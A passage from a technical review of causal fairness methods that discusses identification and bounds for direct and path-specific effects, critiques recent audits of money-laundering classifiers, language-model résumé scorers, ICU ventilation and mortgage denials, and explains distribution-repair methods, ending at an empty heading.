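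The counts for Berkeley's six largest departments satisfy the inequalities easily. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and none violated them. They concluded that fairness was "undecidable", because the data are consistent with both a university that ignores sex and one that does not.

No pattern of admission decisions at Berkeley could have violated the inequalities. They can fail only when a large share of applicants choose the same department, and Berkeley's applicants were spread too widely. Department C has the largest sum, about 0.26. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, with the same people applying, its sum would have been only 0.44, and the other departments would have had even lower sums.

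The corresponding bounds on the controlled direct effects are just as wide. If hidden factors affect both department and decision, the 20-point gap against men in department A is compatible with a direct effect of being a man anywhere from −80 to +84 points.

A test based on the NDE is weaker still. Bhadane and colleagues used known bounds on the NDE when every variable is binary, and found that some data violate the inequalities without ruling out an NDE of zero, again because opposite biases in different departments can cancel. "Undecidable" therefore describes these records accurately, but it is not evidence that the university was fair. To get further, an auditor would need to know more about the applicants, such as where they lived and how well prepared they were.

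### People missing from the data

Selection bias arises when the chance of appearing in a dataset depends on the variables under study. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. All the men apply, along with all the qualified women and half of the unqualified women. An employer that hires every qualified applicant, regardless of sex, will hire 50% of the men who apply and 67% of the women. If the records don't include qualifications, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 17 percentage points in favour of women.

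Sex does not affect qualifications here, but the two are associated among applicants. The counterfactual question also becomes harder to state, because some of the men in the data would not have applied if they had been women. Jake Fawkes, Robin Evans and Dino Sejdinovic raised this problem for causal fairness methods in 2022. It probably affects criminal justice data in particular. The COMPAS records cover only people who were arrested, and the police may need less evidence to arrest members of one group than of another.

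The Berkeley data cover only people who applied to the six largest of 85 departments. Bhadane and colleagues point out that allowing for this selection would not change their conclusion, because it would only add to the models that could explain the data, which already include models of both kinds.

### Options when an effect is not identified

The most direct remedy is to measure the hidden confounder. If Berkeley had recorded each applicant's residence, and nothing else confounded department and decision, the mediation formula would work with residence as a covariate. When the confounder cannot be measured, Nabi and Shpitser suggest using reliable proxies for it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) develops this approach for the case where the recanting witness is hidden. The approach requires further assumptions about how the proxies relate to the variable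 they replace.

Another kind of measurement can help even if the confounder stays hidden. Suppose sex affected the choice of department only through L, the mathematics courses that applicants took at school. Steen and Vansteelandt show that, in a graph of this form, E[Y(a, R(a′))] = Σ E[Y | a, l] p(l | a′). We would compare men and women who took the same courses and wouldn't need to adjust for department. But the courses must account for the whole effect of sex on department, must affect admission only through department, and must share no hidden cause with either. Steen and Vansteelandt regard such conditions as often unrealistic. They surely are for mathematics courses, since a committee that sees an applicant's grades will use them.

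Nabi and Shpitser also consider replacing the effect of interest with an identified effect along a larger set of paths. In the construction example with a hidden cause, the effect along A → Y alone is not identified, but the combined effect along A → Y and the paths through children is. This combined effect gives a useful upper limit only if the effects along all the paths have the same direction, since opposite effects would offset each other. Even then, the firm may be held responsible for influences that nobody considers unfair.

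Zhang and colleagues proposed removing paths from the causal model until the effect becomes identified. Nabi and Shpitser reject this as "redefining success", and they seem right. If the auditor believes that a removed path exists, a calculation that assumes it away doesn't describe the employer being audited.

Bounds answer the original question with a range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) computes them by sampling many causal models that fit both the data and a given graph, and reports the range that contains 95% of the answers. This is possible because, when the observed variables take finitely many values, hidden variables with a limited number of values are enough to reproduce any such model. In the COMPAS data, the estimated direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high risk score is between −24 and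 0 percentage points. For the indirect effect of being male, the range is −6 to +17 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

These ranges allow for hidden confounding, but they still depend on the graph, and here the disagreement about the graph matters more than the width of any interval. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to learn their graph from the data, with some corrections from background knowledge. It contains no directed path from race to the COMPAS score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero before any sampling begins. The method therefore attributes the gap between black and other defendants, 23 to 28 points, entirely to common causes of race and the score. Plečko and Bareinboim assumed a graph with an arrow from race to the score and found a direct effect of about 6 points.

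Even when the NDE is identified, data can answer some questions only with a range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) studies the share of people whom a direct effect makes worse off. If a department admits half of its men and half of its women, the share of women who would lose a place by being treated as men could be anything from 0 to 50%. The share depends on whether the same women would be admitted either way, which no experiment shows. Yan and colleagues narrow such ranges using background covariates. They also give an example in which the direct path harms half of the population and the indirect path harms the other half, but each harm cancels a benefit, so nobody is worse off overall.

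Interventional analogues replace natural effects with different quantities that data can determine. We give each person a value G(a′) drawn at random from the values of R that people with the same covariates would have under a′, rather than their own R(a′). The direct effect becomes E[Y(a, G(a′))] − E[Y(a′, G(a′))]. Determining it requires no cross-world independence, and is still possible with a recanting witness as long as we measure that variable. VanderWeele and Robinson take a similar approach when they compare racial groups with equalised circumstances.

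Interventional effects are not tied to individuals. At the construction firm with equal numbers of parents among men and women, half of all applicants pass the test. If we handed out test results at random, the firm would hire all the childless applicants and half of the parents, or 75% of each sex. The interventional direct effect is therefore zero in both stories about who has children, although the path-specific effect is +40 points in one of them. The hiring rate of 75% differs from the actual 55% because random test results remove the link between having children and failing. For the same reason, interventional direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect.

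This approach would not fix the Berkeley analysis either. Even if we assigned departments at random in the calculation, we would still need to know how applicants would fare in departments they did not choose, and we cannot learn that from the records because of the hidden confounder.

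## What recent audits with direct effects have found

Auditors who can run a trained model on altered inputs have less trouble with hidden confounding than those who, like the Berkeley researchers, have only records of past human decisions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have estimated direct and path-specific effects in both settings.

### Querying a trained model

Banks use classifiers to flag transactions that may involve money laundering. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, measured how much three such classifiers depend on the country a payment comes from. Real bank data are confidential, so they used a simulated dataset of 5.08 million transactions, about 0.1% of which involve laundering. The dataset does not record countries, so they assigned one to each account based on its bank's name or,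 failing that, the currency the bank used most.

Country is the protected attribute A, with the United States as the baseline. The resolving variable R is the account's activity, a single number that rises with the count and value of its transactions. In the graph, all other inputs, including currency and payment format, are covariates that country does not affect.

Multerer and colleagues computed the NDE by setting the country to a, keeping activity at the value it would have had in the US, and running the classifier. The classifier is itself the equation for Ŷ, so they only had to estimate the equation for activity. Their regression explained 80% of the variance in activity.

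The table gives direct effects for 21 countries as multiples of the flagging rate when every sender's country is set to the US. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct and the share of laundering caught into a detection score from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | F1 without country and activity | F1 with them | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.53 to 0.43 |
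| GNN-GIN (graph network) | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.79 to 5.90 |
| GNN-PNA (graph network) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.46 |

The 5.90 is for accounts labelled Saudi Arabian. The baseline flagging rate for GNN-GIN is given as 0.093, which must be a percentage because laundering is so rare, so the direct effect raises the rate from about 0.09% to 0.64%. These accounts also had the highest laundering rate in the simulation, 0.45% against 0.10% for the US, and the model may have learned this difference. The country names are only labels in invented data, so the result has no bearing on the real countries.

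Multerer and colleagues conclude that the classifier which gained most from the extra features also violated fairness most, a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The pattern is plausible, but three classifiers without confidence intervals are weak evidence for a general rule.

The indirect effects are less reliable than the direct ones. For XGBoost, the indirect effect lies between 0.45 and 0.63 for 18 of the 21 countries, although average activity differs considerably between them. This may be due to the method, which sets the country to a by keeping the recorded activity of accounts in a and using the regression's predictions for all others. Each comparison with the US therefore also replaces recorded values with predictions for US transactions, 45% of the dataset, and predictions vary less than recorded values. The NDE avoids this problem because both of its terms use the same activity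 values.

Graph networks complicate even a simple query because they also use information about neighbouring accounts. Multerer and colleagues changed the country for many transactions at once and left the payment network unchanged. They also ran a useful check that auditors of past decisions cannot run, setting the country of US accounts to the US, which should have no effect. A few predictions still changed because their software rescaled the inputs after each intervention.

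The query measures only how the classifier uses the country label and, through R, activity. When the audit changes a German account's country to the US, the account still pays in euros. If country affects currency, both the direct effect and the total effect omit that influence. Multerer and colleagues acknowledge that country probably affects some of the features they treat as covariates.

### Résumés that do not state the applicant's sex

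Collections of real résumés seldom record applicants' sex or race. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US survey data, trying to preserve the real relationships between sex, race, age, education, experience, name and state. Language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description. Vision-language models scored an image of the résumé, with or without a synthetic photo of the applicant.

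In Yu, Park and Moon's graph, sex or race affects four mediators: education, years of experience, name and state. They classify education and experience as business necessity, and name and state as redlining attributes. Their NDE holds all four at baseline. They estimated it from the scores with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of group membership and tolerates some error in either. The 95% intervals come from 500 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data.

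Yu, Park and Moon examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, 80 of which had no photos. In 49 of those 80, the interval for the NDE excluded zero. They conclude that the models infer sex or race from details such as names and use it directly, so leaving sex or race off the résumé does not prevent discrimination.

The models may well respond to names, but the NDE does not measure that response. Without a photo, the résumé depends only on the four mediators, the applicant's age and random details unrelated to sex or race. If we change the applicant's sex and hold the mediators fixed, the text stays the same, and so does the score, apart from randomness in the model's output. The true NDE is therefore zero in all 80 cases, and only about 4 of the intervals would exclude zero by chance. If a model infers sex from a first name, its response belongs to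 the path through the name under the definition.

The likely cause is that Yu, Park and Moon simplified the data to make the estimates more stable. They replaced first names with categories such as "male-typical" or "neutral", grouped the states into four regions and reduced education to three levels. Men and women in the same category still have different names, so the estimated effect of sex includes the effect of those differences. Few men have female-typical names, so there are also few scores for estimating how a model treats such men. The bootstrap repeats these errors in every sample, so its intervals don't reflect them.

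Yu, Park and Moon note that nobody knows the true bias of a language model, and they suggest testing the method on models with a known bias. The method already fails a similar test on the résumés without photos.

An auditor could have avoided the problem by replacing each photo on the women's résumés with one of a man and having the model score the résumés again. Yu, Park and Moon object that inserting attributes by hand disrupts their natural relationships with other features. But the NDE requires this kind of mismatch, since it changes the attribute while holding the mediators at their baseline values.

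Adding photos to the résumés noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. When the model InternVL2-8B scored construction labourers, the estimated direct effect of being male was 0.14 points without photos (interval 0.06 to 0.21) and 7.36 points with them (6.94 to 7.78). The résumés were otherwise the same, so errors from the name categories are unlikely to explain such a large change.

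#### Moving the name out of R

Holding name and state fixed when measuring discrimination is odd if they are redlining attributes. When R contains only education and experience, the direct effect includes the influence through name and state. The table shows this direct effect for text résumés of accountants, in points on the 100-point scale. Positive numbers favour men.

| Model | NDE with all four mediators in R | Effect through name and state | Effect with only education and experience in R |
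|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | −3.05 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 1.52 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.22 | −2.63 | −0.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 5.25 | −6.21 | −0.96 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite seems to favour men by more than 5 points under the first choice of R and women by about 1 point under the second. The last column adds the two before it, which only approximates an NDE because Yu, Park and Moon average the effect through name and state over two orders in which the mediators could change. The sums also have no intervals. The last column is still probably closer to the truth. The true NDE in the first column is zero, so the large numbers with opposite signs may be mostly the same error counted twice.

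For software developers, GPT-4o-mini gave men and women nearly equal scores, with a total effect of −0.03 points (−0.17 to 0.11). Education and experience favoured men by 1.63 points, and the remaining paths favoured women by 1.66. This supports Yu, Park and Moon's argument that a comparison of average scores can miss effects that cancel each other out.

### Treatment decisions in intensive care

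Clinicians' decisions cannot be rerun with changed inputs, as a predictor's can. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin and tend to overestimate it in patients with dark skin, which can delay treatment. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how such differences in readings affect the use of invasive ventilation. They analysed 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database covering hospitals across the US, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, from a single medical centre in Boston.

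The protected attribute is race, with white patients as the baseline and Black patients as the comparison group. Age, sex and earlier illness are covariates. Let H be the laboratory results and vital signs after admission, and V the oxygen measurements, which consist of the oximeter reading, a more accurate blood test and the difference between them. In the graph, race affects H, V and the treatment Y, H affects V and Y, and V affects Y. The effect of interest is

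E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, V(a′, H(a)))]

In both terms, patients have the general condition they would have if they were Black, and clinicians treat them as Black. Only the second term uses the oxygen measurements they would have if they were white and in that condition. Comparing the terms isolates the paths that run from race directly into V. The estimator was doubly robust, and Zhang, Jung and colleagues rescaled its weights to reduce their variance.

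| Outcome | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation (hours) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

A recent audit concluded that racial differences in oximetry have little effect on who receives ventilation but a larger effect on how long it lasts, and that the size of the effect varies between datasets.

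The intervals look far too narrow. MIMIC-IV includes only about 400 Black patients. When Zhang, Jung and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated patients modelled on eICU, its standard error for the chance of ventilation was 0.7 percentage points in samples of 32,000. The eICU interval implies a standard error of about 0.01 points. The intervals may reflect the uncertainty in the average of 500 bootstrap runs rather than the variation among the runs. If so, the effects on the chance of ventilation may not be distinguishable from zero.

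V also includes the blood test, which measures the patient's actual oxygen level fairly accurately. The effect therefore combines the oximeter's errors with real differences in patients' oxygen levels. Zhang, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that V contains variables that are "not intrinsically unfair". To measure the harm done by oximeters alone, one would treat the actual oxygen level as a resolving variable, which could change the estimate considerably.

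When Zhang, Jung and colleagues left out the other mediators, H, as earlier research had done, the estimated disparity through oxygen measurements became larger and sometimes changed direction. Including H requires the further assumption that no hidden factor affects both H and V. Race takes the value a for H and a′ for V, so a hidden common cause would create a recanting district, and the data could then not determine the effect. Undiagnosed lung disease is an obvious candidate, because it can alter both breathing rate and oxygen levels.

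Audit results still depend on assumptions when the causal graph is learned from data. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares graphs that several algorithms produced for heart-failure patients. Some influences were classed as indirect effects in one graph and as confounding in another, and a measure relating fairness to predictive usefulness changed sign.

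### Mortgage denials

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) studies 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The resolving variables are the debt-to-income ratio, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, income and credit score. The covariates include the income level and minority share of the applicant's census tract, a small area used for official statistics.

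Rajamanickam applied a doubly robust estimator to a sample of 30,000 applications and found a total effect of race of 7.9 percentage points. The interventional direct effect was 1.9 points (0.1 to 3.6), and the interventional indirect effect was 6.1 points (4.1 to 8.0). Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the disparity operates through applicants' finances, and that the 1.9-point direct effect is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

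Rajamanickam had to impute one of the mediators, the credit score, from the interest rate for approved applicants and from the lender's stated reasons for denial for the others. This is a serious defect because the imputed score depends on the decision it is supposed to help explain. Comparing Black and white applicants with the same score partly means comparing people who received the same decision, which could distort both effects.

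The direct effect is also sensitive to hidden confounding. Rajamanickam reports an E-value of 1.68, so a hidden factor could explain away the 1.9-point effect if it were associated with both race and denial by risk ratios of at least 1.68 each. For the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the same formula gives an E-value of only about 1.1.

Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race. This is a stronger claim than the definition of the effect supports. If a lender considers savings or job history and the dataset lacks them, any influence of race through those features bypasses R and counts as direct, even if the lender never considered race.

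The result also depends on whether neighbourhood variables are treated as covariates or mediators. Black applicants lived in tracts where minorities made up 58% of the population on average, compared with 27% for white applicants. The direct effect averages the racial gap in denials among applicants with the same finances and the same kind of tract. Reclassifying the tract variables as mediators, by moving them into R, would change only the weights in that average, from the tracts of all applicants to those of white applicants, who make up 92% of the total. The direct effect would therefore stay close to 1.9 points. If no covariates remained, the total effect would be the raw gap of 7.5 points, and the indirect effect would fall to about 5.6. Rajamanickam suggests that the reclassification would increase the indirect effect and decrease the direct one, but that does not follow.

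The result could change much more if we treated the neighbourhood as a redlining attribute. The neighbourhood's influence on denials would then count as part of the direct effect, which would probably be larger than 1.9 points.

### Is the interventional effect a lower bound?

The interventional direct effect uses finances drawn at random from white applicants with the same covariates, so it can differ from the NDE. Rajamanickam argues that it cannot exceed the NDE if worse finances never reduce anyone's chance of denial, an assumption called monotonicity.

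Besides this assumption, the proof relies on the observation that Black applicants have worse finances on average, which is not among the stated conditions. That observation would not help anyway, because both direct effects use the finances applicants would have if they were white. Among applicants with the same covariates, those finances and the random draw have the same distribution, so neither is worse on average. The proof then replaces the random draw with its average and cites Jensen's inequality. This step requires the chance of denial to rise by less with each further deterioration in finances, which monotonicity does not imply.

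Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, derive the exact difference. If R is 0 or 1 and the attribute is randomly assigned,

NDE − interventional direct effect = Cov(R(a′), [Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0)] − [Y(a′, 1) − Y(a′, 0)])

Each square bracket is the effect of R on one person's outcome. Monotonicity means neither bracket is negative, but their difference and the covariance can each have either sign.

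A small example shows the bound failing. Suppose race is unrelated to which of these groups an applicant belongs to:

| Share of applicants | Debt if white | Debt if Black | When the lender denies the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | high | high | never |
| 25% | low | high | only if the applicant is Black and has high debt |
| 25% | low | low | only if the applicant is Black and has high debt |

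More debt never helps anyone here, and Black applicants have more debt, so the example satisfies both monotonicity and the extra condition in the proof. To compute the NDE, we make everyone Black but give them the debt they would have if white. Only people whom the lender never rejects then have high debt, so the NDE is zero. For the interventional effect, we assign high debt at random to half of the applicants. Half of the last two groups are now Black with high debt, so the lender rejects them. The interventional direct effect is 25 percentage points, so it is not a lower bound on the NDE.

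Rajamanickam's companion claim, that the interventional indirect effect is at least as large as the natural one, also fails, because here the natural indirect effect is 25 points and the interventional one is 12.5. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that the two interventional effects add up to a different total. Here that total is 37.5 points, while the total effect is 25. The two totals also differed widely in an illustrative analysis of a US housing-voucher experiment, where Yu, Ge and Elwert estimated a total effect on mental health of 0.084 and an interventional total of 0.002. Rajamanickam's split into 77% and 23% therefore needs more justification than the definitions provide.

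Estimating the interventional effect is also a problem here, for the same reason as at Berkeley. Rajamanickam's graph allows hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, to affect both finances and denials, but the standard assumptions listed by Yu, Ge and Elwert rule this out. In the example, the hidden factor is the group an applicant belongs to. One third of Black applicants with high debt are denied a loan, and half of white applicants have high debt, so Rajamanickam's formula gives 1/3 × 1/2, or 16.7 percentage points. This differs from both the NDE of zero and the interventional effect of 25 points.

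If the mortgage market has hidden factors of this kind, the 1.9 points need not equal either direct effect or bound the NDE. If it has none and cross-world independence holds, the two direct effects are equal, and the 1.9 points are an estimate of the NDE that could as easily be too high as too low.

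## Repairing the distribution so that the effect disappears

A lender that finds a direct effect in its past decisions may want a new predictor without one. A model trained to predict those decisions accurately will tend to reproduce the effect. One solution is to change the data distribution before training so that the effect is zero or small, while keeping the new distribution as close as possible to the old one.

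### Changing the decision table

Zhang and colleagues proposed such a repair in 2017 for data in which each variable takes only a few values. Their causal model has a probability table for every variable, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives P(v), the probability of a complete record v. The repair changes only the table for the decision, which leads to new probabilities P′(v). Zhang and colleagues choose the table that minimises

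Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²

where the sum runs over all possible records. Under the new table, the direct effect and the effect through redlining attributes must each be at most τ (tau), whichever group is the baseline.

Since the other tables stay the same, each effect is a weighted sum of entries in the decision table, so the constraints are linear. The objective is quadratic, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.05, or five percentage points, a threshold they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

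They tested the repair on Adult, a widely used dataset of US incomes, and on the Dutch census of 2001. In both, sex was the protected attribute and marital status was the redlining attribute. The table gives the effect of being male on the probability of the favourable outcome.

| Data and outcome | Direct effect, before and after | Effect through marital status, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 0.025 → 0.013 | 0.175 → 0.049 |
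| Dutch census, occupation | 0.220 → 0.050 | 0.001 → 0.001 |

The two effects that were too large end up at or just below the threshold, because reducing them further would change the distribution more than the constraint requires.

To test whether repairing the training data also repairs a predictor's output, Zhang and colleagues repaired part of the Adult data, trained two classifiers on it and applied them to the remaining people. The predictions had a direct effect of 0.023 and an effect through marital status of about 0.04, with an accuracy of about 80.5%. They argue that the repair should carry over in general, because it changes only the decision table and a predictor learns that table. This argument covers a predictor that outputs the new probabilities but not one that outputs the likelier decision, since a small gap in probabilities can become a large gap in decisions, as in the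 earlier example where a company hired every man and no woman.

In the same experiment, with an older method that edits the features, the effect through marital status was 0.050 in the training data but 0.167 in the predictions. This comparison may be unfair to the older method. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) describes it as editing both the training and test data, but Zhang and colleagues seem to have edited only the training data. Their Adult data also have 65,123 records, while the full dataset has 48,842. The difference of 16,281 is the size of the standard test file, so they may have included that file twice.

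The method's main limitation is the size of the table. A decision with 10 yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows, and one with 30 needs more than a billion. Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute in the Adult dataset to two values to keep the calculations manageable.

### The closest distribution with an acceptable effect

Nabi and Shpitser replaced the tables with statistical models in 2018, which allows for continuous variables and many features. They begin with a path-specific effect that someone has judged unfair and that the data can determine. They then set a lower bound ε_l and an upper bound ε_u on the effect. The repaired distribution p* is the distribution q that minimises

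D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

subject to ε_l ≤ (unfair effect under q) ≤ ε_u.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and it grows when q gives low probability to records that are common under p. It isn't symmetric, so the order of p and q matters. This section uses the order from *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019).

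The choice of distance affects the repair. Suppose 80% of a firm's applicants are men, the firm hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and nothing mediates or confounds the effect of sex. To remove the effect entirely, both groups must have the same hiring rate.

- With squared distance, each group counts in proportion to the square of its share of applicants. The best common rate is (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.3)/0.68 = 48.8%.
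- With Kullback–Leibler divergence, each group counts in proportion to its share. The best common rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46%, the firm's original overall rate.

The divergence has a practical advantage too, because it leads to maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting statistical models. We can write it as

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log p(v) − Σ p(v) log q(v)

The first sum does not depend on q. The second is the average log probability that q assigns to records drawn from p, and we can estimate it by averaging log q(v) over the records we have. That average is the log-likelihood divided by the number of records, so minimising the divergence is approximately the same as maximising the likelihood.

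So Nabi and Shpitser approximate p* by choosing the model parameters α that solve

maximise L(α), subject to ε_l ≤ g(α) ≤ ε_u

where L is the likelihood and g is an estimate of the unfair effect. This is often a hard problem, because the likelihood can have several peaks and the constraint is usually a complicated function of the parameters. Later work makes it easier, either by rewriting the likelihood so that the effect is a single parameter, as Nabi and colleagues do, or by deriving formulas for the best constrained predictor, as in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024).

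The constraint applies to an average, so opposite biases in different departments can still cancel. If they cancel exactly in the original data, p* equals p and the repair changes nothing.

Chiappa and Gillam object that constraining the parameters distorts the process that generated the data. At the construction firm, for example, the unfair effect of −6 combines a direct penalty of 2 points for women with a loss of 4 points for the one extra child they have on average. Replacing the penalty with a bonus of 4 points would make the effect zero. So would keeping the penalty and assuming that women have half a child fewer than men, since −2 + (−0.5) × (−4) = 0. Constrained maximum likelihood selects the combination of such changes that best fits the records. A repaired model may therefore be partly wrong about the applicants, even though the unfairness came from the firm.

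### Three ways to estimate the effect

The result also depends on how we compute g. For the NDE, there are three models we could use: an outcome model E[Y | A, R, C], a mediator model p(R | A, C) and an attribute model p(A | C). Each estimator below needs a different subset.

The plug-in estimator puts the fitted outcome and mediator models into the mediation formula:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_r (E[Y | a, r, cᵢ] − E[Y | a′, r, cᵢ]) p(r | a′, cᵢ)

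where i runs over the n people in the data.

The inverse-probability-weighted estimator uses the recorded outcomes and needs no outcome model. Writing 1(·) for a quantity that equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ { 1(Aᵢ = a)/p(a | cᵢ) × p(rᵢ | a′, cᵢ)/p(rᵢ | a, cᵢ) × Yᵢ − 1(Aᵢ = a′)/p(a′ | cᵢ) × Yᵢ }

The weights make the comparison group resemble the baseline group in R. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men apply to department 1, everyone else applies to department 2, and women are the baseline. Each man in department 1 then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each man in department 2 gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If only 1% of men applied to department 1, each of them would get a weight of 80, and a few decisions could largely determine the estimate.

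The third estimator comes from Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*. It uses all three models. Let η(a, a′, c) = Σ_r E[Y | a, r, c] p(r | a′, c), which is the fitted average of Y(a, R(a′)) for people with covariates c. The estimator averages the following terms over everyone in the data:

- the plug-in difference, η(a, a′, c) − η(a′, a′, c)
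- for people with A = a, the error Y − E[Y | a, r, c], with the same weight as in the previous estimator
- for people with A = a′, the difference E[Y | a, r, c] − η(a, a′, c), divided by p(a′ | c)
- for people with A = a′, minus the error Y − η(a′, a′, c), also divided by p(a′ | c)

The last three terms correct the first. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser prove that the estimator is triply robust: it approaches the true effect as the sample grows if any two of the three models are correct. They also develop more stable versions for cases where the weights vary widely.

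### How a wrong outcome model can hide the effect

A misspecified outcome model, one that cannot represent the real relationship, can make the plug-in estimate zero when the effect is not. Take the two departments again, with equal numbers of male and female applicants and these admission rates:

| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% (80% of women apply here) | 60% (20%) |
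| Men | 60% (20% of men apply here) | 40% (80%) |

An analyst fits a linear model with separate terms for sex and department but no interaction. The regression weights the two departments equally, so their 20-point differences cancel. The fitted model gives every applicant a 44% chance of admission, so the plug-in NDE is zero and the constraint appears satisfied before any repair. But if the university treated women as it treats men, it would admit 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of them instead of 44%, so the true NDE is 12 percentage points.

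The other two estimators recover those 12 points if the models for sex and department are correct. The weighted average of the men's outcomes is 56%. The triply robust estimator starts from the plug-in value of zero, and its correction for the men's prediction errors adds 12 points.

Nabi and Shpitser warn that if the estimate relies on a wrong outcome model, satisfying the constraint may not remove the discrimination. Such errors are probably common, because developers often choose an outcome model for its accuracy on new data, even if it doesn't describe the true relationship. Nabi and Shpitser therefore recommend the weighted or triply robust estimator for such models.

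The danger is greater for a repaired dataset than for a predictor. In the example, a predictor that gives everyone 44% has no direct effect, regardless of how the admissions committee makes its decisions. An analyst who reported that the committee's own decisions had no direct effect would be wrong by 12 points.

### What the constraint actually controls

The recommended estimators create a different problem. The plug-in estimate is the NDE of the fitted distribution, so setting it to zero makes that distribution fair in the intended sense. The weighted estimator combines fitted weights with the recorded outcomes, which the repair doesn't change, so the fit can reach zero only by distorting the weights. The triply robust estimator also depends on the recorded outcomes. It approaches the effect in the original data if at least two of its models are correct, so when that effect is large, forcing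 the estimate towards zero requires at least two of the models to be wrong.

Nabi and colleagues simulated 5,000 records with an NDE of 2.19 and constrained the estimated effect to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The mixed estimator in the table combines the attribute and outcome models.

| Estimator in the constraint | Models it constrains | Divergence from p | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
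| No constraint | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in | outcome, mediator | 0.395 | 3.46 |
| Inverse-probability-weighted | attribute, mediator | 0.101 | 5.01 |
| Mixed | attribute, outcome | 0.240 | 2.80 |
| Triply robust | all three | 0.082 | 4.87 |

If the optimisation worked properly, the plug-in fit is by construction the closest distribution to the original, among those the models can represent, whose NDE lies within the bounds. Any closer fit must have an NDE outside them. The triply robust fit therefore can't be the closest fair approximation, although Nabi and colleagues describe it that way.

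We can check this for the weighted estimator. In the simulation, the direct effect for a person with covariate C and mediator R is 2 − 2C + R + RC, where C follows a standard normal distribution and R is 0 or 1. The constraint changes the models for A and R but not the outcome model. The term 2 − 2C averages 2. The term R + RC is negative only for people with R = 1 and C below −1, so its average cannot be less than about −0.08. The NDE of the fitted distribution is therefore at least 1.9 for any mediator model, even though the constrained estimate is 0.05.

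A still has no direct effect on these models' predictions, but for a different reason. With the weighted and triply robust estimators, the repaired model scores a new person using only C, which A does not influence. This is also why those two fits have the largest prediction errors.

### When the repair amounts to dropping the attribute

With a linear outcome model, the constraint becomes very simple. Suppose

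Y = w₀ + w_a A + w_r R + w_c C + noise

where A is 0 or 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 while R keeps its baseline value changes Y by w_a, so the NDE is w_a. Requiring it to be zero means setting w_a to zero, and Nabi and Shpitser note that this is the same as leaving A out of the regression. With looser bounds, the fit keeps A but limits its coefficient.

Leaving A out also changes the other coefficients. Suppose Y = 2A + R + noise and, as in the running example, R = 2A + U1. Half of the people have A = 1, and U1 has variance 1. Without A in the regression, the coefficient on the test score R rises from 1 to 1.5, because a high score now also serves as evidence that A = 1. The direct effect falls from 2 to zero, but the indirect effect rises from 2 to 3, which offsets half of the reduction. The predictor satisfies the constraint but gives the test more weight than it has in the equation for Y.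 It would therefore fail Plečko and Bareinboim's requirement that the effect along an allowed pathway be the same for the prediction as for the real outcome.

The equivalence also requires that A affect no other input except through R. In the running example, the predictor with λ = 0 ignores A and still has an NDE of 1.5 because it uses the proxy X. To reach zero, a developer would have to remove the proxy as well or set λ to −1.5. Setting λ to −1.5 openly uses a person's race or sex to offset the proxy, which could raise its own legal objections.

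Logistic models for yes-or-no outcomes have a similar shortcut. If θ_a is the coefficient on A, the direct effect on the odds-ratio scale is approximately exp(θ_a) under some additional assumptions, including that the outcome is rare. The repair then only has to keep θ_a close to zero.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

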